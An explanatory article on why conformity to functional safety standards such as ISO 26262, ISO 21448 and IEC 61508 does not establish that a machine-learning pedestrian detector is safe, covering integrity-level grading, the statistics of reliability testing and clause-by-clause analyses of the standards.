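# Conformity to Safety Standards and Actual Safety in Machine Learning Products

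## What safety standards ask for and what conformity means

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking is a driver-assistance function that brakes a car when it is about to hit a person. Sensors scan the road ahead, and software determines whether an object in front is a person. In camera-based systems, recognition typically relies on machine learning, meaning developers train a model on example images instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like.

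A company that wants to sell such a detector will normally develop it under one or more safety standards. The detector has conformity if it meets the written requirements of the standard or law in question, as shown by documents, tests or an assessor's judgement. Safety is a different property. It means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm in actual use, where risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. (Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, an article on how Chinese engineers translate "safety" and "security", finds much the same definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a common reference for people who write standards.) A detector can have either property without the other, as these invented cases show:

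| | Safe in use | Unsafe in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Conforms** | The developer completes every required activity, and the detector very rarely misses anyone on the roads where customers drive. | The developer completes every required activity, and the detector often misses people in dark clothing at night. |
| **Does not conform** | The developer never wrote the required hazard analysis, but the detector works well. | The developer skipped both the analysis and the tests, and the detector fails often. |

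The difficult case is a detector that conforms to safety standards but is unsafe, because everything a buyer, a regulator or a court would look at first is in order. A safe detector that doesn't conform may lose its maker sales but hurts nobody, and an assessor has a fair chance of stopping a detector that is neither safe nor conforming.

One accident doesn't prove that a detector is unsafe. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, points out that the road-vehicle standard starts from the principle that nobody can eliminate all risk, only unreasonable risk, and that it defines "unreasonable" by reference to "valid societal moral concepts". The definition of safety therefore includes a judgement about what harm is acceptable.

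### Who writes standards, and what gives them force

A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements for a product or for how people make it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft standards, and the national bodies then vote on them. Technical Committee 22 handles road vehicles. When ISO published *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* in 2011, a standard needed approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that voted. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) works closely with ISO and covers electrical technology.

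These documents are voluntary in themselves but can become binding, most commonly through contracts. For example, a carmaker can make conformity a condition of buying a camera system from a supplier. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) lists requirements for relations between customers and suppliers as part of what the series provides.

Conformity can also matter in court. In the EU, as Schildbach described the law in 2018, a manufacturer was liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not at fault. Some countries, including Germany, made an exception if the manufacturer could prove that the state of technology at delivery had made the defect impossible to recognise or avoid. Legal commentators regarded ISO 26262 as a more or less complete record of that state of technology. In the United States, a manufacturer could strengthen its defence considerably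 by showing that its safety work matched or surpassed the industry's best practice. Schildbach knew of little or no case law on ISO 26262 and expected most suits to settle, so his account of how courts would treat the standard is informed opinion.

EU law can also give a standard a direct legal effect, called the presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support EU laws. If the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard and a product follows it, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so the manufacturer doesn't have to find its own way of demonstrating that it does. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider or an outside body establishes that a product meets the legal requirements. A notified body is an outside organisation that an EU state has designated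 to carry out this assessment. The EU's AI Act uses all of these mechanisms.

### The general standard and its descendants

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and software systems working correctly. According to IEC (2026), its purpose is to give committees a basis for their own industries' standards and to give developers a standard to use directly where their industry has none. The published edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

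ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It first appeared in 2011, and the current edition dates from 2018. A draft of the third edition reached the voting stage in October 2026, at least for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of the series, limits the standard's scope to hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. The 2011 edition explicitly excluded "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when nothing is wrong with it.

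That exclusion mattered little for an airbag, but it leaves out much of the danger from a camera that has to recognise people. ISO 21448 covers that danger. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains that the standard was added because ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals only with departures from it. ISO's list of causes of harm without malfunction includes a function's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly and its lack of robustness to varying sensor inputs, both of which ISO describes as particularly relevant to machine learning.

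ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors or inadequate outputs of AI elements, mainly machine-learning models. Developers use it together with the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a division in which ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the trained model, while ISO 26262 still applies to the complete vehicle function and the conventional components around the model.

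ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover different causes of harm. If a car fails to brake for a woman crossing the road, which standard applies depends on why it failed to brake.

- The cause may be a random hardware failure. A logic gate in the processor sticks at one value, for example, and the detector's output is garbage. Such failures occur infrequently and by chance, in one unit and not in its neighbour, so engineers can give them a probability.
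- It may be a systematic fault, such as a programmer's mistake in the formula for the time left before a collision, or an error in the specification that the programmer followed. Every car with that software has the fault, and the same conditions will bring it out each time.
- Or it may be a functional insufficiency, a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm without any component having broken. The camera works and the program runs as its developers intended, but the sun is low behind the woman and the model doesn't recognise her.

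ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures and systematic faults, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. The boundary is partly a convention. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could count as a systematic fault, but justifies the separate standard on the grounds that developers need different measures to address functional insufficiencies.

### From a hazard to a grade

The functional safety standards share a basic procedure. Developers list the ways the system could hurt someone, grade each one, derive safety requirements, build the system with methods appropriate to the grade, verify the result, and submit the work to independent assessment. The grade, called the integrity level, determines how rigorous the development must be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262 has automotive safety integrity levels from ASIL A to ASIL D (the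 strictest).

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system built in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects, and a learned model uses the camera image to classify them as people or not. SMIRK is a research demonstrator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle. Their hazard workshop, modelled on the one in ISO 26262, identified the risk of missing a pedestrian and the risk of braking hard for something that isn't one ("ghost braking").

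Under ISO 26262 a developer rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in the situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether an average driver could still avoid the harm, with C3 meaning that this is difficult or impossible. Schildbach gives the rule that turns the ratings into a grade. If none of the three is zero, add them up:

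$$S + E + C = 10 \Rightarrow \text{ASIL D}, \quad 9 \Rightarrow \text{C}, \quad 8 \Rightarrow \text{B}, \quad 7 \Rightarrow \text{A}$$

If the sum is 6 or less, or any score is zero, the event gets no ASIL. It is labeled "quality management", and ordinary good engineering is enough.

Borg and colleagues rated severity and controllability in words. A missed pedestrian has very high severity, but controllability is also high because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. The first two rows below translate these ratings into the nearest classes, with the highest exposure assumed throughout. The third row assumes there is no driver.

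| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian, driver at the wheel | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Ghost braking | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Missed pedestrian, no driver able to intervene | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

Failing to detect a person gets a lower grade than braking for nothing because the grading takes into account that the driver is supposed to be watching the road anyway. Without that driver, the same failure moves up two grades. Schildbach expects controllability to rise to C3 for self-driving vehicles in general.

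The grade also depends on judgement. SMIRK is meant for rural roads, and an analyst might argue that pedestrians rarely step in front of cars there. Lowering the exposure from E4 to E2 brings the first row down to 6, so the missed pedestrian no longer has an ASIL. Industry tables of exposure values limit this freedom for many common situations.

None of the three scales measures how often the detector fails. Exposure measures how often the situation arises, not how often the detector malfunctions in it. The analyst assumes that the malfunction happens and assesses how bad it would be. An ASIL D rating therefore specifies how much care the developer must take, and two detectors with the same rating could have very different miss rates.

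### From the grade to a finding of conformity

For each hazardous event, the developer writes a safety goal. The goal inherits the event's ASIL, and every requirement derived from the goal inherits it too. A requirement derived from several goals takes the highest ASIL among them. Two sufficiently independent components may carry lower ASILs if each can satisfy the requirement alone. SMIRK's top-level requirement is that the system shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements for the learned component: identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, and reject inputs that don't resemble the training data.

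The ASIL then determines which methods the developer should use. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) surveys 83 software methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262. The standard marks each method at each ASIL as highly recommended ("++"), recommended ("+"), or having no recommendation for or against it ("o"). For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) discusses the table on handling errors in the software architecture, where graceful degradation is the only mechanism highly recommended at ASIL C, while independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended at ASIL D.

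Verification works back up from the smallest parts to the whole vehicle, checking each level against its requirements. The ASIL also determines how independent the checking must be, according to the summary of the standard in Salako and Muhammad (2026), *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Assessors commonly work from a safety case (or assurance case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for SMIRK's learned component rests on 34 separate items, including data sets, test results and inspection records, even though it covers only that component on a very restricted set of roads.

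To claim conformity with ISO's 2011 edition, a developer had to comply with every requirement, unless a planned tailoring of the safety activities showed that the requirement didn't apply or an assessed rationale showed that the departure was acceptable. For alternative methods, the developer had to choose a suitable combination and give a rationale for it, and a rationale based on the methods listed in the table was sufficient. Under these rules, developers have to argue their case and assessors have to agree, but much of the argument is about whether the developer chose and carried out appropriate activities.

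### Process and outcome

A process requirement obliges a developer to carry out or document an activity. An outcome requirement sets a measurable level of performance that the product must reach, or of harm that it must not exceed. SMIRK has examples of both. In its review process, reviewers read the requirements specification individually, met to compare the problems they had found, and later checked the corrections. Its outcome requirements state that the pedestrian detector must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and that in 99% of runs of five consecutive images (half a second of video), it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

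Borg and colleagues, not ISO, set those figures, adapting them from earlier research on pedestrian detection. They observe that standards such as ISO 21448 leave it to each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Putting a number in an outcome requirement does not guarantee safety, because a miss rate per image in a simulator does not directly measure the rate of injuries on real roads.

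ISO draws a different distinction within ISO 26262, between requirements with a technical focus and process requirements that demonstrate an organisation's capability. A technical requirement can prescribe a design feature, such as protecting one program's memory from another, without specifying how often the finished product may fail.

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, measured in fit, where 1 fit is one failure in a billion hours of operation. The target is 10 fit at ASIL D, or one failure in 100 million hours, and 100 fit at ASIL B and C. Ordinary software development has no equivalent targets, and Schildbach gives the usual reasons: software errors are systematic rather than random, independent teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes, and nobody can test software as exhaustively as hardware. Engineers therefore widely regard the development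 process as the most important factor in software quality. The main exception is the "proven in use" argument, which lets a developer bypass the process for a component with a sufficiently good record in the field. At ASIL D, the observed incident rate must be below 1 fit.

A learned detector counts as software, but it differs from the software this reasoning was meant for. With specified code, an engineer writes down what the program should do, a programmer turns each requirement into instructions, and a reviewer can trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it. Nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image that way. SMIRK's developers instead supplied labelled images, and training adjusted the numerical weights of a neural network until its answers matched the labels well enough. The requirement "identify pedestrians" is written down, but no particular line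 of code implements it. Skoglund and colleagues stress that such a model is largely opaque, so an assessor can't establish by inspection or formal proof that it meets its safety requirements. They also stress that its behaviour depends on the training data and can become unpredictable in rare conditions unlike those in the data. A reviewer can still check that the developer collected the images carefully and followed the training plan, but someone has to run the detector to measure how often it misses people.

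## Why following a process cannot establish a failure rate

IEC 61508 assigns a range of failure rates to each safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that runs continuously, the range is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for SIL 1, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for SIL 2, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3, and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4. A buyer who sees "SIL 3" on a pedestrian detector could reasonably conclude that it fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours.

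For hardware, engineers can support that conclusion with a calculation, because they know from experience how often each type of component breaks. For software, the standard recommends development methods for each level, much as ISO 26262 does. Ladkin, in *The Use of Formal Methods*, observes that the software requirements mostly concern the development process, and that nobody has reliably shown a causal link from process to product quality. One recommended method is "formal methods", the use of rigorous mathematics to establish properties of a program. A company could claim to have used formal methods if an experienced engineer used a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements, but also if a summer intern did the same exercise for course credit and got the requirements wrong.

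Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, report that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but highly recommends it only at SIL 4. They contrast this with the warning in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, that development to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

### How much testing a rate requires

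If the process doesn't supply the number, a developer could try to measure it. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial (an hour of operation, say) and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

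As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence in this sense means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that claim would also need an estimate of how likely different rates were before the test.

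To show that a system's failure rate is below the upper limit of SIL 3, a developer solves $3/n = 10^{-7}$ and gets $n = 3 \times 10^7$ hours, or about 3,400 years, without a failure. The figure in an advisory annex to IEC 61508 on pre-developed software is ten times higher because it is based on the lower limit of each band.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours to show the upper limit | In years | Hours in the IEC 61508 annex (95%) |
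|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 | 3 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 | 3 × 10⁹ |

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the wait for a flight system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. On a single test rig, the expected wait for one failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 rigs, it is still 114 years. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten rigs.

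They also considered whether developers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Testing is much faster for a system that rarely receives inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls from a million years to 1.3. This might be practical for an emergency shutdown system, but not for a controller that processes ten inputs a second.

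Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of a further $t$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Without good reason to trust a system beforehand, an observer who has seen it run for 1,000 hours without a failure can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first watch a billion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a 1,000-hour test for a system with a target median time to failure of a million hours. The observer must more or less believe in the million hours before the test, because the test adds almost nothing to that belief.

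*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the classical calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Even in the most favourable case, with no deaths at all, a developer would need 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse. Driving that far would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the developer would need about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are more than 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to support a claim about injuries. A large commercial fleet can accumulate hundreds of millions of miles, but only after the cars are on sale.

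In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones called the assumptions behind Kalra and Paddock's figures simplistic. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agreed that their central assumption, that the car and its use never change, is normally wrong, but defended the conclusion. Strigini argued that a claim is overoptimistic if the driving record cannot support it even when every past mile counts as relevant evidence. Strigini's reservation was instead that nobody develops a car without taking precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

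### The argument from fault-free software

The simplest argument for placing great confidence in a product before testing begins is the track record of its development process. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced an ultra-reliable product all $n$ times it was used, an observer with no prior view should put the probability that it will succeed next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. They add that even 11/12 is probably too high, since the next project may differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter.

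Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a much better argument. They accept that reviewing documents and code can't directly measure how often a program will fail. What it can do is make people more confident that the program has no faults at all, at least none that could cause a failure of the severity in question. Call the probability of this $q$. If the program does have faults, let $p$ be the probability that it fails on a given demand, such as a flight. A fault-free program never fails, so the chance of surviving $n$ independent demands is

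$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ demands}) = q + (1-q)(1-p)^n$$

As $n$ grows, $(1-p)^n$ shrinks towards zero while $q$ stays the same. If a process justifies 99% confidence that the software is fault-free, the chance that it never fails is at least 99%, whether the aircraft type makes a thousand flights or a billion. No feasible amount of testing could support such a prediction by itself.

Certifiers would still want some protection in case the software has faults. Rushby and colleagues show that if $q$ is above 0.9 and the aircraft has already completed more than a tenth of the flights in question without failure, the predicted chance of survival is well above $q$. Test flights number about a thousand, while all the aircraft of one type may make a hundred million flights or more over their lifetime, so testing falls far short of a tenth of the total. But a regulator doesn't need to predict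 the whole lifetime at the start. A small fleet makes few flights in its first six months, and if those go well, they support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six. Rushby and colleagues regard this as the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in industries such as commercial aviation.

It also gives the integrity levels a sensible meaning. DO-178C sets 26 objectives for software at Level D and 71 at Level A, and on this reading the extra work raises $q$. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) similarly proposes that higher levels should remove more uncertainty, and suggests testing whether standards meet this requirement. McDermid suspected that some would fail, including EN 50128, a European standard for railway software.

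For conventional software, the argument is sound in form, but its weak point is $q$, which someone has to estimate by judgement. Rushby and colleagues proposed ways to do this, such as asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a particular type of flaw, but they acknowledged that this method has weaknesses. If $q$ had to come from track record alone, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would require 98 fault-free products out of 98 to reach 0.99.

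### Why the argument fails for a learned detector

For a learned pedestrian detector, setting $q$ takes no expert judgement, because the developers have usually seen it fail. SMIRK's requirement allowed it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians. Once a detector has a known error rate above zero, $q$ is effectively zero and the formula reduces to $(1-p)^n$. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 encounters without a miss, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 100,000.

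The argument of Rushby and colleagues depends on fault-free software never failing. A developer might instead define a fault as a departure from the specification, so that a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians is fault-free if the specification allows 7%. A good process could make $q$ high under that definition, but fault-free detectors would still fail. If $p_0$ is the miss rate of a detector that meets its specification, the protective $q$ in the formula becomes $q(1-p_0)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, like the rest of the formula.

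The statistical methods that grew out of this tradition had a similar gap. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that they dealt with systems such as nuclear protection software, where testers expect to see no failures, whereas AI systems do fail in operation. Salako and Muhammad calculate how one failure changes an assessor's confidence. Their hypothetical safety monitor has made about 900 billion classifications without error, enough for 95% confidence in a very low failure rate, and then makes a mistake. If the assessor distinguishes false alarms from misses and has evidence that neither can be arbitrarily rare, the monitor needs about ten trillion more error-free classifications to restore the 95%. An assessor who doesn't record which type of error occurred would ask for roughly a thousandth of that and be overconfident. If the assessor can't rule out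 that one type of error was supposed to be practically impossible, no amount of error-free operation is enough. The targets are illustrative, but the example shows how much the method depends on the absence of failures.

### Putting a guard around the detector

The fault-freeness argument may still apply to a guard outside the model. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends treating learned components as untrusted black boxes and checking them from outside while the system runs. If the guard is conventional software and catches every dangerous output, the relevant $q$ is the probability that the guard is fault-free. The learned detector can then be wrong quite often without the system failing dangerously.

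This works when the guard can recognise danger without doing the detector's task. To limit ghost braking, for example, a short conventional program could cap how hard and for how long the car brakes on the detector's output. The program wouldn't need to recognise pedestrians, and engineers could review it line by line, but they would still have to show that the permitted braking is safe for the traffic behind.

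A missed pedestrian is harder for the guard to catch, because the guard must first detect the person. It could brake for every object on the radar, but that would bring back the ghost braking. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may have to use AI too. It would then have its own miss rate, and its $q$ would also be near zero.

Two imperfect detectors are better than one, but usually by less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input on which one version fails is likely to be difficult, which makes the other version more likely to fail on it too. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If they failed independently, both would miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. Now suppose that all the misses occur in the hardest 1% of encounters, such as people in dark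 clothing at night, and that within this group each detector independently misses one person in 100. Each detector still misses one in 10,000 overall, but both miss the same person once in a million encounters, 100 times as often as if all their failures were independent.

Daniels and Tudor recount a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written conventional programs also failed together substantially more often than independence would predict. Les Hatton later analyzed the same data and found that a majority vote among three versions was still 5 to 9 times as reliable as a single version. That gain is worthwhile but far too small to turn a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ into 10⁻⁸.

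### Which number the integrity level describes

An invented example shows how much this matters. A braking system's hardware meets a target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which equals the 10 fit that ISO 26262 sets for random hardware failures at ASIL D. Its detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car meets one pedestrian per hour for whom it needs to brake. The total rate of failures to brake is

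$$10^{-8} + \left(1 \times 10^{-4}\right) = 0.00010001 \text{ per hour}$$

| | Hardware | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Average time between failures, driving nonstop | 11,400 years | 14 months |
| In 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day | 1 every 1,000 days | 10 a day |
| Covered by the integrity level's numerical target | Yes | No |

The detector accounts for 99.99% of the failures. Making the hardware ten times as reliable would prevent about one failure in 11,000. Yet the integrity level's numerical target applies only to the hardware.

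The example overstates the danger in some respects. One such pedestrian an hour is a lot, and the driver may brake or the pedestrian may step back after a miss. If drivers prevented injury in 99 of every 100 misses, the detector's contribution would fall to 10⁻⁶ per hour, still 100 times that of the hardware. The rating also depends on the unit. For functions that are rarely needed, IEC 61508 has a separate scale that counts failures per demand, and one failure in 10,000 demands falls within SIL 3 on that scale. At one demand an hour, the same detector's failure rate is ten times even the SIL 1 limit for continuous operation.

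Testing can at least show that a miss rate is no higher than one in 10,000. By the $3/n$ rule, this takes 30,000 encounters without a miss, which 100 cars driving nonstop would collect in under two weeks if each had one encounter an hour. A detector that missed exactly one in 10,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time, so in practice the developer needs a better detector. To match the hardware, the developer would have to show a miss rate of one in 100 million, which takes 300 million encounters without a miss.

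### When the 3/n bound is too optimistic

The bound assumes that trials are independent and that the failure probability is constant. Camera data violate the independence assumption. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 30,000 images without a miss and reports a bound of one in 10,000. If the images come from 300 encounters, with 100 nearly identical frames from each, the detector will tend to get all the frames from an encounter right or all of them wrong. The effective number of trials is then closer to 300, and the bound is closer to one in 100.

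Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Muhammad model an assessor who isn't certain that the trials are independent. At first, each failure-free trial raises the confidence that the assessor can safely claim, but after enough of them that confidence starts to fall and eventually approaches zero. This happens because an unreliable classifier would also produce a very long failure-free run if it stayed in easy conditions, and the data alone can't exclude that explanation. The more confident the assessor is in independence, the longer the run has to be before the confidence they can claim starts to fall.

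The bound can fail when conditions change, even if the trials are independent. A detector might miss one pedestrian in 100,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night. If a tenth of the test encounters happen at night, the measured miss rate will be about one in 9,000. If customers have four tenths of their encounters at night, the same detector will miss about one in 2,500. Daniels and Tudor give an example from conventional software, a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. Applying the $3/n$ rule at that point would put its failure rate below one in 11,000 hours, but the program would have failed the next day.

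Daniels and Tudor conclude that statistical models of software reliability mostly don't deserve confidence. Their examples don't justify so broad a conclusion, since a developer can sample night driving deliberately and count encounters rather than frames. They make a stronger case that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, and that after any change the count starts again unless someone can justify keeping the old data. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network at once, so a developer who retrains the detector every three months would need either another 30,000 clean encounters each time or a good argument that the earlier ones still count.

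## Clause-by-clause studies of the functional safety standards

Several researchers have gone through the standards clause by clause to find out whether a developer can complete the required process for a learned detector. This matters even if completing the process can't establish how often the detector misses people. Such a study can identify a clause that makes no sense for a neural network, or one that a developer can satisfy without learning anything about the product. It can't show that anyone gets hurt as a result, because a developer may notice the gap and do more than the text requires, and a product may be safe or unsafe for reasons that no clause mentions.

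### Which ISO 26262 methods carry over

*An Analysis of ISO 26262*, by Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki, counts 75 techniques in Part 6, the standard's software section. Of these, 34 apply to a single software unit and the rest to the architecture that connects the units. The paper assumes that developers use machine learning only inside a unit, and sorts the 34 techniques into three categories.

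| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OK | The technique works unchanged | Testing boundary values; injecting faults by breaking links in the network |
| Adapt | The technique works after some modification | Walk-through |
| N/A | The technique concerns program code and has no counterpart in a trained model | Never using a variable name for two things |

The researchers classed about 40% of the techniques as N/A, and the share was about the same among the more strongly recommended ones. Most of the techniques that work unchanged treat the unit as a black box. The highly recommended techniques that carry over mostly belong to the lower ASILs, so the list is least helpful at the higher ASILs, where a failure would be most dangerous.

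The 40% figure mainly measures how much of Part 6 assumes a language like C or Java, not how much protection is lost. The researchers note that the same assumption causes problems for functional programming, a mature technology. The rule about variable names exists so that human readers don't confuse two quantities and overlook a bug. A neural network has no variable names, so dropping the rule doesn't itself reduce protection. Protection is lost because no reviewer can read the trained model and find the mistake. The researchers therefore suggest that the standard should state the intent of each technique and accept any mature method that achieves it.

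Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, read the same results more favourably. They report that 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques carry over, directly or with adaptation. They also point out that the analysis doesn't cover how effective these techniques are against the new kinds of failure that machine learning brings. This limits both readings, because a technique that can be applied may still be ineffective against those failures.

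Salay and Czarnecki went further in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They asked how many verification and testing methods survive if the developer has no complete specification, or if nobody can interpret the implementation. For each ASIL $a$ they calculated a score:

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

Here $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ still works and 0 if it doesn't. $R(m,a)$ is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. A score of 1 would mean that the developer loses nothing. These are the averages over the four ASILs:

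| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural network that recognises pedestrians lacks both a specification and a readable implementation, and the study gives no score for that case. But a method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is, so the scores for such a network can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

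The paper proposes using partial specifications to recover some of the loss. A developer can require, and check, that anything the detector labels a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, or that shifting a person sideways in the image never changes the answer. The paper also proposes that, at the start of development, developers must choose ordinary programming for any requirement they can specify completely. For example, "detect obstacles within 10 metres" would go to a programmer, while "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" would need a learned model.

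The clause requiring unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality at every ASIL carries over to machine learning almost unchanged, but its strictness makes it awkward. Salay and Czarnecki take it to mean that each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment. A programmer can always fix a known error in conventional code, but a trained model normally gets some test cases wrong. A detector that just met SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians would leave 700 failures to assess in a test set of 10,000. A developer who assessed them all carefully would learn a lot about the detector.

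### Completing a method without learning much

Other clauses are much easier to satisfy. ISO 26262 requires developers to measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code their tests execute. The simplest measure is the share of statements that run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests exercise. MC/DC, the strictest measure the standard lists, also requires tests showing that each condition independently affects the decision. These measures are useful for conventional code. If a braking program has a separate branch for speeds above 80 km/h and the tests never enter it, the coverage report will show that braking at those speeds was not tested.

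The code that runs a typical image-recognition network multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and passes the results to the next layer. It performs the same operations on every image, so a developer can test it with a single photograph of an empty road and report 100% statement coverage. An untrained network with random weights would get the same score. If the code has a branch at each artificial neuron to output zero when the neuron's sum is negative, one photograph will usually exercise both sides of that branch, because some of the thousands of neurons will have negative sums and others won't.

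Researchers have proposed coverage measures for the model itself, such as neuron coverage, which counts how many neurons the tests have activated at least once. Salay and Czarnecki think that measures like this can achieve the clause's purpose, but that seems optimistic. Two images could in principle activate all of a network's neurons between them, while 1,000 neurons that are each on or off can form up to $2^{1000}$ patterns, or about $10^{301}$. High neuron coverage is therefore weak evidence that the tests have covered the combinations that will occur on the road.

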